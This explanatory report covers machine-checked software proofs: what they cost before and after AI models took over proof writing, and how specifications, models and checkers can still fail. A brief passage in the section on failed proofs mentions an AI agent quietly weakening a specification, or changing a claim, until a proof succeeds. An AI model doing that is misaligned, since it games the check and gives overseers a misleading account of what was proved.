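# Software liability, certification and procurement when machine-checked proofs become cheap

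## What is a machine-checked proof of software, and what did one cost before AI?

A machine-checked proof of software is a mathematical argument that a program does what a written statement requires for every input it could receive, and a second program checks each step. Computer scientists call the practice formal verification. For decades almost nobody outside research used it because, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes, a proof took years of expert effort. AI models now do most of that work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes one case in which they verified a small teaching operating system in 102 days for under $3,000 in AI subscriptions plus rented machines. Negligence law, aircraft and security certification, software contracts and insurance all developed when such proofs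 were too expensive for nearly every software maker. It is unclear what will happen to each of these once an ordinary firm can afford proofs.

### A function that reads the n-th item of a list

For example, a function might take a list and a whole number n and return the item at position n. If the list has L items, stored one per cell in consecutive memory cells starting at address s, then item n is in cell s + n − 1.

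The specification states precisely what the function must and must never do. Here it has three clauses, which must hold for every list and every n. If n is between 1 and L, the function returns the item at position n. For any other n, it returns "none". It never reads memory outside the list.

A function is meant to return the nth item of a list of L items, stored in memory from cell s onward. The programmer writes code that returns "none" if n is greater than L and otherwise returns the contents of cell s + n − 1. A tester tries a five-item list with n equal to 1, 3, 5 and 6. Every answer is right, and every line of the code has run at least once. But if n is 0, the function reads cell s − 1, which belongs to another part of the program and might hold a password.

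The tests showed that the function works for four inputs. If n is a 64-bit number, it has about 18 quintillion possible values, and trying them all on a single list would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. Real bugs occur in such untested cases. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Amazon's DynamoDB database that got through design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing.

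A proof has to cover three cases. If n is greater than L, the first line returns "none", as the specification requires. If n is between 1 and L, then s + n − 1 is between s and s + L − 1, so it is one of the list's cells, and that cell holds item n. If n is less than 1, the function reads a cell before the start of the list, so no valid step leads from the code to the specification and the proof fails. Once the programmer adds a check that n is at least 1, this case can be proved too, and the proof covers every whole number n and lists of every length.

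To have a machine check this, someone writes the argument in a formal language such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A proof checker then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of logical rules. (Users of Lean and Rocq call the checker the "kernel", which has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

### Why the author of a proof need not be trusted

A proof checker rejects an argument with a gap in it, whether the argument came from a professor, a careless contractor or an AI model that produces nonsense nine times out of ten. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026), a personal account by a computer scientist who has worked on both proof and testing, treats an AI model in this setting as a fallible source that can keep producing candidate proofs. The model's mistakes can waste time, but they cannot make a working checker accept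 a false proof.

The checker is small enough to examine. The paper *seL4*, about an operating-system kernel whose proof became the standard example in the field, estimates that someone could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. A buyer, a regulator or the other side's expert witness can run the checker again on the same files, whereas the worth of a test report or an expert's signature depends on who produced it and how carefully.

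But the checker only establishes whether the proof proves the statement. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. For the list function, it includes the specification, the mathematical model of the programming language or processor, the hardware and the checker, as well as the assumption that L is the length of the list, unless another proof establishes that. seL4's first proof, finished in 2009, assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the start-up code were correct. According to the seL4 project's page on its proofs, small defects have since been found in each class of code that the proof assumed was correct, but none in the behaviour of the code it covered.

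The specification needs the most care, because no checker can detect that it is the wrong one. If the first clause of the list specification were deleted, a function that always returns "none" would satisfy the rest. The proof would be valid, but the statement it proves would be too weak or empty for the proof to be useful evidence about the software. This is called a vacuous proof.

Testing also rests on assumptions. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, points out that testers rarely run their tests on the machine where the software will be used, and must assume that their chosen inputs resemble real ones. Testing is still the practical way to find out whether a specification describes what people wanted. seL4 gives a rough idea of how far the two methods overlap. By the end of the work, its C code had 160 known bugs, of which testing and early use had found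 16 and the proof had found 144. This comparison flatters proof somewhat, because a research group did the testing before the proof work began in earnest, and an aircraft supplier would have tested much more heavily.

### Grades of claim

People mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified", as Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. These meanings differ mostly in what the specification covers.

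The weakest claim commonly proved is that a program never crashes and never accesses memory it should not. For the list function, this means only that it never reads outside the list, so a version that always returned the wrong item would pass. This specification is nearly the same for every program, so nobody has to write down what each one is for. The proof still matters a great deal for security, because writing past the end of a list (a buffer overflow) is a classic way to get hostile code into a system.

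Full functional correctness is a much larger claim. It means that the list function returns exactly item n, or that a whole system behaves only as its specification describes. seL4's 2009 proof is of this kind. Such a proof also rules out crashes and memory errors, as long as the specification permits neither.

Security properties concern what an adversary can bring about. The list function can be correct and still return item n to someone with no right to see the list. For a protocol (a fixed exchange of messages, such as the one that sets up an encrypted connection), the claim might be that no outsider learns the key, whatever messages they intercept or forge. Such claims need their own proofs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) reports that the seL4 team spent a further 7.4 person-months proving integrity, meaning that no program changes data without permission,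 and another 40.7 proving confidentiality, meaning that no program learns data without permission.

Confidentiality was harder to prove because no single run of the system is enough to establish it. The team had to compare pairs of runs that differ only in what should stay hidden, and prove that an observer could not tell them apart. They had to change the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, to make the theorem true. The theorem still does not cover timing, so a program might infer hidden information by measuring how long operations take. A contract or regulation that calls for "verified" software requires very little unless it names the property to be proved.

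### What the seL4 proof cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system cut down to the bare minimum, and it is the best-documented case of what full functional correctness cost when people wrote the proofs by hand. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers about 7,500. The proof runs to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, from the group behind the kernel, puts that at 3,500 printed pages.

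The proof took about 20 person-years. Nine went into tools, libraries and general frameworks, and 11 into the proof specific to this kernel. Writing the top-level specification took about four person-months of that total. Designing and coding the kernel took another 2.2 person-years.

If one expert costs $150,000 a year, including salary and overheads, the proof's twenty person-years cost $3 million, or about $345 for each of the 8,700 lines. On the same assumption, the kernel cost $330,000 to design and write, or $38 a line, so proving the code cost about nine times as much as producing it.

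The 2014 paper puts the cost of the kernel and proof together at $362 a line, while Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives about $700. Much of the gap comes from the different person-year costs that the two figures imply.

| Estimate | Person-years | Cost per line of C | Implied cost of one person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, proof only | 20 | $345 | $150,000 (assumed) |
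| *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, kernel and proof | 22.7 | $362 | $139,000 |
| Same paper, predicted cost of repeating the job on a new kernel | 8 | $127 | $138,000 |
| Klein, whole project including abandoned work | 25 | about $700 | $244,000 |
| Klein, this kernel's verification only | 12 | under $350 | under $254,000 |

The figure of $345 a line is about a third of the industry's rule of thumb for certifying software at EAL6, which was $1,000 a line. EAL6 is the second-highest grade in Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $8.7 million and produced weaker evidence than the proof. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, since certification involves more than verification. Proof cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering with no special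 assurance.

A per-line figure also hides how effort grew with program size and how much work changes required. Effort grew roughly with the square of a program's size, according to microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team. By that rule, a program ten times as long would take a hundred times the work. Changes also took too much work for any company that ships weekly updates. One new feature altered less than 5% of seL4's code but required about a person-year of new proof, 17% of the original effort.

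### Who paid for proofs, and why others did not

The buyers of proofs had either small, stable pieces of code whose failure would be very expensive, or a certifier already asking for strong evidence. Airbus used CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. Because of that proof, Airbus could let the compiler optimise its code, which cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%. Smart-card makers proved properties of the platform their cards run on, after certification at the highest Common Criteria grade had looked prohibitive. Researchers verified pieces of widely used cryptographic code, where one mistake can expose everybody's traffic. Amazon's cloud division verified the engine that decides whether each customer request is allowed.

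Everyone else decided against proofs. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that, for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs was lower than the cost of the proofs that would have removed them. He adds that users bear much of the cost of a bug instead of the developer. At $345 a line, this second reason hardly mattered, because a developer who had to pay for every bug would usually still have decided against a proof. It matters more as proofs get cheaper, because a firm may then skip an inexpensive proof only because its users would bear the cost of the bugs.

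### The legal terms and the parties

Existing law and practice have several ways of shifting that cost back or preventing it, though the details differ by country. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and the injured person has to show that a careful firm would have acted differently. Strict liability covers harm caused by a defective product, without proof of carelessness. A contract warranty is a seller's promise about what the product is or will do. The buyer can enforce it even if nobody was careless, but software licences commonly limit it to almost nothing. Certification is a finding by a regulator or an accredited body that a product meets a published standard. It may be required before the product can be sold, but it does not by itself determine who pays if the product does harm.

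Suppose the faulty list function runs in a hospital infusion pump, where it looks up the dose for each hour of the day, with n equal to 0 at midnight. The developer wrote the code or directed the writing of it. The model provider supplied the AI model that produced the code or the proof. The verifier, which may be the developer or an outside firm, wrote the specification and ran the proof, if there was one. The certifier approved the pump. The deployer is the firm that puts the software into use or sells it under its own name. Here that is the pump's manufacturer, which may not have written any of the code. The customer is the hospital. The injured third party is the patient who receives the wrong dose. The patient has normally signed no contract with any of the firms that made the pump or its software, so a warranty usually doesn't help, and a claim against them has to rest on negligence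 or strict liability.

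## How much has AI cut the cost of proving software correct?

AI has made the proof itself cheap. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports about 1.6 million lines of Rocq proof for the xv6 teaching kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, while a hand proof of that much code would have cost about $2.3 million at seL4's rate of $345 per line of code.

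Experts still directed the work. They set the overall plan, helped design the intermediate layers and specifications, and wrote prompts about three times as long as the finished paper. If three of them had worked full time for all 102 days, at $150,000 a year each, their time would have cost about $126,000. On that assumption, the job cost about one-eighteenth as much as a hand proof, and almost all of the cost was the experts' time. The two kernels and their theorems differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

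### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

A much larger project, which Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published in October 2026, avoided most of the specification work by reusing existing tests. Fuzzing tests a program by automatically feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source libraries, the shared components that other programs build on. Each library has at least one fuzz harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library.

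*Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on this method, describes a pipeline that compiles a library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a simple instruction set. A Claude agent then writes a Rocq proof about that program, and the Rocq kernel checks it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers put in their own code). A fuzzer can only test a sample of those inputs. Because the proof is about the compiled program, it does not assume that the compiler is correct, unlike seL4's first proof.

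If a harness reads its input as a list and a number n and passes both to the faulty list function, the agent's proof would fail at n = 0. The project found hundreds of bugs during its proofs. According to *Pre-QED*, some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and says that Claude also prepared fixes.

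The project covered 239 harnesses across 123 libraries, but sources disagree on the length of the proof. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both give 180 million lines, while Keles writes of a billion. The smaller figure is more consistent with OpenNET's report of about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. At that length, proofs for 239 programs would total about 143 million lines, whereas a billion lines would mean an average of more than four million per program.

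These theorems are of the weakest kind that people commonly prove, and they cover only the way a particular harness calls the library. *Pre-QED* shows that a library can still have bugs when such a proof holds. If the harness always asked the list function for item 1, the proof would cover every list but miss the bug at n = 0. The paper publishes replacement harnesses that model every legal use of 29 libraries, as open challenges for others to prove. Reusing the old tests saved a great deal of specification work but produced weaker theorems.

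The same project tried to prove some stronger claims. OpenNET describes a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it matches a formal account of Python's behavior. The team then tested whether that account was accurate, which the proof could not show, by running more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The two interpreters agreed on 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so involved known edge cases.

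### Signal's messaging code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Its system, AlphaProof Code, writes proofs in Lean, and the work took four weeks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a small command-line program that sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. The program is built with libsignal, Signal's reference implementation. The researchers examined its compiled form for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design that most phones use.

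The proofs don't cover the rest of libsignal or key generation, which creates the secret numbers that everything else depends on. If those numbers were predictable, an outsider could read the messages even though every theorem would still be true.

Against an attacker with ordinary computers, the theorems cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy (someone who steals a key cannot read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (the conversation becomes safe again some time after a theft). They assume that the underlying cryptographic operations are as hard to break as cryptographers believe. A separate proof covers a future attacker with a quantum computer, but only for the secrecy of the opening handshake. That proof is symbolic, which means it assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the right key.

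EconoTimes reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean, while the company's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives over three million. The two counts may cover different parts of the work.

The proofs assume that about 26,000 lines of security specifications and processor description are correct, and that number matters more to anyone relying on the result. Those lines are only 0.4% of the larger total, but they are three times as long as seL4's entire C code.

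The team tested the security theorems by putting two historical bugs back into the program, and machine-checked proofs showed that each bug violated a theorem. This is useful evidence that the theorems are not vacuous, because a vacuous theorem would have held for the broken versions too, but two known bugs are a small sample. The agents also flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

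### Proofs for the machines people use

Few people run software on RISC-V. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that most users of the 123 libraries have x86 or ARM processors and the standard Linux C library, glibc. In mid-September 2026, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began work on a framework for proving properties of x86 programs. By the end of October they had published a Lean proof that covers one such program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Leip believes it is the first proof of its kind.

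Leip uses strcmp, a routine that compares two pieces of text, to illustrate the difficulty. The RISC-V version in the simple C library that Anthropic and Theorem used has 14 instructions, four of them jumps, while the version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps. A plain C program with glibc on x86 also tends to run about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches its own code.

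The theorem shows that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It does not rule out a crash during start-up. It covers one thread, and assumes that the processor is the model in Zellic's development machine, every request to Linux for memory succeeds, and nothing outside the program interferes. Because glibc picks different routines for different processor models, a customer with a different model could be running code that the theorem does not cover.

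### How quickly the models have improved

Theorem's *lf-lean* provides an early measure of how much human work AI can save. The company had AI models translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq to Lean, and prove each translation equivalent to the original. The models did 97% of them without help. People solved six of the remaining 39 in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the other 33. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years to do all of it, and calculates a 350-fold saving. The 15 hours exclude the work of building the system that generated the theorems, and nobody tested the 2.75-year estimate.

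Theorem also compared four benchmarks on which AI had to write a program and prove it correct. It used the time-horizon measure of METR, an independent AI evaluator, which rates tasks by how long they take a person. Theorem timed people on the hardest problem that AI had solved in each benchmark. The curve through all four benchmarks rises faster than the curve through the first three, and is closer to METR's curve for ordinary programming. But it rests on only four points, and the one that steepens it comes from a company that sells verification. The times also cover only writing the programs, not proving them correct.

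But the October results support the same conclusion. The *lf-lean* proofs ran to about 215,000 lines, and the project with Anthropic produced more than 800 times as many. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, but output on that scale shows that the human labour of writing proofs is no longer the limiting factor.

### Which costs have fallen

Generating proofs has become far cheaper because an agent can cheaply retry until the checker accepts its work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes one specialist with consumer AI subscriptions who, in five weeks, directed a group of agents in building a chain from application code through a verified compiler to a processor design that was sent for manufacture. No person read any of the proofs. The chip was only partly verified, since just 288 of the 902 storage elements in the submitted design came from sources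 that Lean had checked. Hickey also cautions that one formal-methods specialist may not be typical.

Writing and reviewing the specification has become only somewhat cheaper. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification firm Runtime Verification, argue that this work is now the bottleneck, along with modelling and the choice of assumptions. They discuss a case in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a model formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run does not establish whether the code is correct.

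When a program is a translation or a faster version of an old one, the old program can serve as the specification. In Theorem's scheme, a person reviews the definition of "equivalent" once, and software then produces the precise statement of equivalence for each new case. A bank can use this approach to move its accounts program to a modern language, though the new program will reproduce the old one's mistakes.

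New software has no earlier version to match, so somebody has to decide what it should do. Hickey's method starts with a written objective. Agents search it for gaps and contradictions, then interview the person who wrote it. Once the theorem is proved, that person reads simplified restatements of it, which Lean has checked against the full version. In two weeks of July, the project's checks caught more than 250 errors, including claims with the wrong scope and mistakes in the statements, and no incorrect proof got into the record.

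Modelling the machine and its environment is expensive only the first time. Zellic's x86 model took experts and AI weeks to build, but proofs about other programs can reuse it. Leip says the same is true of the checker. The first firm to verify software on an unusual medical chip would have to pay for a model of that chip, and its competitors might get the model for free if the firm published it.

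Checking a proof takes machine time and no human reading, but there is much more to check. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of source code, compared with 23 for seL4. De Moura, who started the Lean project, says verifying something as large as Signal would be slow and painful without Lean's new tools for large proofs. According to slides from Lean (2026), running several independent kernels on the same proof can expose a bug in one of them.

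Repairing proofs after code changes used to be a serious obstacle. According to the Lean slides, Z3, an earlier automatic prover, was too brittle for whole programs because small edits to the code broke its proofs. An AI agent can now retry the proof after each edit, which should take little human time if the specification stays the same. A new feature changes what the software is supposed to do, so people have to revise the specification and review it again. There is less evidence on repair than on first proofs, since most of the results above concern one version of a program.

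### A cost estimate for one library

The Anthropic and Theorem project's 180 million lines average about 1.46 million per library, which gives an estimate for a firm that wants the same no-crash theorem for one average library. The best guide to the number of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) is Anthropic's account of its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean for that proof and used about six billion output tokens, including its reasoning, or roughly 460 a line.

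| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of proof | 1.46 million | 180 million lines across 123 libraries |
| Output tokens | 675 million | About 460 a line, from Anthropic's Fermat proof |
| Cost of output | $17,000 | Assumed price of $25 per million tokens |
| Cost of input | $17,000 | Assumed equal to output, since agents reread their files constantly |
| Specialist's time | $11,500 | Assumed four weeks at $150,000 a year |
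| Total | about $45,000 | |

The token figure is probably the weakest part of the estimate, because it comes from mathematics. Proofs about compiled code are more repetitive and may need less reasoning per line. The xv6 project's subscriptions came to less than $0.002 a line, which would put the AI bill for this library at about $2,700 instead of $34,000. That excludes the rented machines, and a flat monthly subscription can be much cheaper than paying per token. A firm might expect to pay between $15,000 and $45,000, including the specialist.

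This pays for a proof of one version. Rust, a programming language popular for security-sensitive code, releases a new version of its standard library every six weeks. A firm that kept the same schedule and started each proof from scratch would spend up to $290,000 a year on AI alone. It should be able to avoid most of that by dividing the proof into parts. Theorem's agents relied on the parts they had already proved and worked only on the new one, so a change inside one component need not mean redoing the proofs of the others.

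### Where proofs are still expensive

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would take formal verification into the mainstream. He also expected demand to grow, because he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Keles, who had argued around the same time for testing alongside proof, wrote eleven months later that verification had gone mainstream. Theorem goes further and expects verified development to become easier to scale than ordinary development, because human review cannot keep up with the code AI writes. Kleppmann's and Theorem's claims are predictions, and Theorem has a commercial interest in its own.

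The evidence that AI has cut the cost of proof is least convincing for large programs that do many things at once. Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and a proof has to cover them all. The theorems for the 123 libraries leave threads out, and so does Zellic's model. The xv6 proof handles threads, but experts designed its layers, and xv6 is a small kernel, while Linux has tens of millions of lines.

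Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that legacy languages such as COBOL may lack both a precise mathematical definition and tools for proving properties of programs. Someone would have to supply these before an AI agent could begin verifying old software.

User interfaces are hard to prove correct because much of what people want from them is hard to state precisely. The maker of an infusion pump could prove that pressing "stop" always halts the motor, if its model of the pump is right, but it could not prove in the same way that a tired nurse will read 1.0 on the screen as one and not ten.

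## What can still go wrong in software that has been proved correct?

Suppose the maker of the infusion pump adds the missing check to the list function and gets a valid proof, and a patient still receives the wrong dose. That can happen in five ways. Each involves a mistake in a different piece of work, so who is responsible for the harm may depend on which mistake occurred.

| Failure | How the pump gives the wrong dose |
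|---|---|
| The specification does not say what people need | The specification numbers the 24 doses from 1, but the pump numbers the hours from 0. The patient gets nothing at midnight and every other dose an hour late. |
| The proof is vacuous | The theorem assumes that the list has 24 doses and also, in a line left over from an older pump, that it has at most 12. No list meets both conditions, so the theorem holds for any code at all. |
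| The model does not match the code, machine or environment | The proof treats a dose as a whole number of any size, but the chip stores it in 8 bits, so 300 units become 44. |
| The fault is in a part nobody proved | The function returns the right dose, and an unproved motor driver delivers it twice. |
| The proof checker is wrong | A bug in the checker lets it accept a proof that skips n = 0, and the function still reads the cell before the list. |

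### The specification does not say what people need

AI models now write both specifications and proofs, and researchers have started to measure how often the specifications are wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The agents had to write a specification of each problem for Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. The researchers ran every specification as a program to see whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Some test cases came from contestants who were trying to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, other leading models 51% to 58%, and open models less than 26%. The models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could solve in code.

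A specification for finding the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list can be wrong in several ways. It can omit the condition that the list is sorted. It can accept any place where the number occurs, so a program can return the third 20 in a row of three. Or it can reject "not found", which is sometimes the right answer. People usually notice a specification that rejects right answers, because they cannot prove a correct program against it. A specification that accepts wrong answers may cause no trouble until somebody uses the software.

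*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a proof establishes when the AI also writes the specification. Five older models, including GPT-4o, attempted 762 tasks, and Verus accepted about half of the 13,716 results. Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed three further checks: the specification was not trivial, it correctly separated known right answers from wrong ones, and Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification. In one task, the function had to return a shortest list from a collection. The AI's specification required the right length but not that the list come from the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3] it allowed [9].

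The 42.3% figure somewhat overstates the problem. More than half of the programs that failed a check did so only because Verus could not prove the two specifications equivalent, though they may be. The others, about 24% of all the programs Verus accepted, had an identifiable defect.

A formal translation of a mathematical statement can also be well formed but have the wrong meaning. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by the best system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, as well formed, but two AI judges from different companies both found the meaning correct for only 57.7% of the 227 statements. Three human reviewers then examined the 67 translations that Lean had accepted but the judges had not both approved, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed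 54 as real errors.

Letting the agent see Lean's error messages and try again raised the share of well-formed statements by 49 points on average, but 22 of those points came from statements that failed the judges' test of meaning. Retrying does no harm when an agent is proving a fixed statement, but an agent that is writing the statement can get rid of the errors by changing the claim.

Newer models do much better on this test. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each got about 95% of the statements to compile without tools, and GPT-5.2, as the judge, accepted 83% from each. A review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4 of the 54 statements that GPT-5.2 rejected. However, Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

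Existing code can also mislead whoever writes the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes a test that gave AI models a written requirement and a program that violated it. A specification that follows the requirement should make the proof fail. Only a third to a half of the well-formed specifications were correct in this sense. A firm that asks an AI to specify its old software could therefore get a specification that treats bugs as intended behavior, and a proof that the software meets it.

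### The proof is vacuous

Real rules can be as empty as the pump's theorem about a list with both 24 doses and at most 12. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) found that 12 of 113 formal rules about who may do what in a computer system applied to nothing. One restricted "Registered Private Receivers" in a document system where all 16 private receivers were unregistered. It would be easy to prove that the system never breaks this rule, and an analyst might believe that the proof protected something.

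Contradictory assumptions are harder to see. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a theorem from a standard reference on mathematical functions. The formal version looked faithful when translated back into English, but a later review of the proof found that two of the theorem's assumptions could not both hold. The project now automatically replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other.

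AI systems can introduce such contradictions while fixing a mistake. For *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) had an AI alter 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning to make each one wrong. Eight AI systems translated both versions of each step into Lean, and another AI tried to prove or refute the translations. A faithful translation of a wrong step is a false statement, so it should be unprovable.

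In one example, a step assumed that 3^x = 5 and reached a result containing the number 45, which the researchers changed to 51. Kimina, a system trained for this kind of translation, correctly let x be any real number when translating the original step, but made x a natural number when translating the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the wrong result became provable.

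All four specialised systems often translated wrong steps into provable statements, and those that were best at translating correct steps did this most. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training the systems to produce statements that Lean can prove. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it much less. The test gives only a lower bound on unfaithful translation, because a statement can be provable or refutable as expected and still mean something different from the original step.

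A high verification rate can also hide how little was proved. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published system in which an AI writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and then converts them to Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each of 164 small tasks ten times. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones did not state what the result should be. For those, Dafny had established little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification.

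The programs were mostly good, since 92.6% passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but nobody could have learned that from the proofs. The result probably has more to do with the prompt than with the model's ability, because the example in the original system's prompt also lacked such a statement. The 1.9% figure is not the share of meaningful proofs, because a program can state its result fully without referring to a separate specification.

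Vempaty and colleagues tested their system, which rejects any program whose proof does not refer to a specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed tests that the AI had not seen. Inadequate specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and the totals do not show which cause accounts for the most failures.

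Proofs can also be meaningful but irrelevant to the goal. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a session in which an AI agent worked on an open problem about how fast a machine can multiply. Lean accepted all 21 of the agent's theorems, but none was a step toward the result the researchers wanted.

Chip designers have long dealt with empty proofs. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect them in 2001, and commercial model checkers (tools that search every state a design can reach) now do so routinely. Tools for software proofs are catching up. These tests can detect an empty statement, but not one that is merely too weak.

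### How far can review and testing of a specification go?

A specification that is short enough to read is the best protection against both kinds of failure. *Pre-QED* gives some idea of when a specification becomes too long to review. Its team checked each replacement harness by hand, but left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries, because each has more than 2,000 functions and the harness would have been too large to review properly.

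Human reviewers also disagree with one another. In one of Zhang and colleagues' audits, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the translations, even though each was only a single mathematical statement. The reference specifications that researchers use to grade other specifications also contain errors. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 references as suspicious and judged 36 of those probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI specifications that had disagreed with it were equivalent to the repaired version.

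AI reviewers are cheaper, but the one that Agarwal and colleagues tried missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their tests caught.

Testing a specification means checking that it accepts known right answers and rejects known wrong ones. Wang and colleagues evaluated this method by making 943 small changes to sound specifications, and their tests detected 82% of the changes. Some specifications cannot be tested this way because they cannot be run. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) translated 1,007 specifications from one verification tool to another and could confirm only 658 by testing. An AI agent reviewed the rest, partly by sampling, and found no errors.

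Failed proofs can also reveal errors in a specification. *KVerus* (2026) reports on AI-written proofs for CortenMM, a memory-management system. The specification for one of its locking steps lacked two necessary conditions, and without one of them the step could try to access the parent of the topmost node, which has none. The proof attempts kept failing until an expert found the gap and added the conditions. Failed proofs help in this way only if the agent reports them instead of quietly weakening the specification until a proof succeeds.

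### The model does not match the code, machine or environment

The best-known case is the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi, which Vanhoef and Piessens published in 2017. A phone and a router exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key, and researchers had proved in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret. An attacker who blocks the fourth message makes the router resend the third. The phone then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter that keeps each packet's encryption different from the last. Because the counter values repeat, the attacker can decrypt some of the traffic.

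The key stayed secret throughout, so the theorem was still true. The theorem's model of the exchange covered how the two sides agree on a key, but not what a device does when it installs one. The 2005 proof was on paper, but a machine check would not have helped, because the proof had no mistakes.

A model also has to describe how other software will use the program. *Pre-QED* gives the example of a small library with functions to open a stream of data, read from it and close it. The existing fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, which never crashes on any input. But the read function compares the requested length with the size of the whole stream instead of what is left of it, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end. In the 29 libraries the team studied, the fuzz harnesses behind the October proofs call on average 22.1% of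 the functions, while the team's own harnesses call 89.3%.

When AI writes a model of real code, the model may describe a different system. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI can describe eleven real systems in TLA+, a language for modelling programs whose parts run at the same time. The systems include Etcd and ZooKeeper, which keep groups of servers in agreement. To measure how well a description matched the code, the team added logging to the code, ran it, and checked whether the description allowed each recorded step.

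In *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, a SIGOPS article by the same team, the leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the real code. Some of their TLA+ descriptions allowed states that the real system never reaches, and others could not reach states that it always does. The models had often reproduced the textbook version of a protocol instead of the version in the code they were given. A proof about the textbook version would be valid, but it would miss any bug that the real programmers had added. These were models from 2025, and agents such as Claude Code did considerably better.

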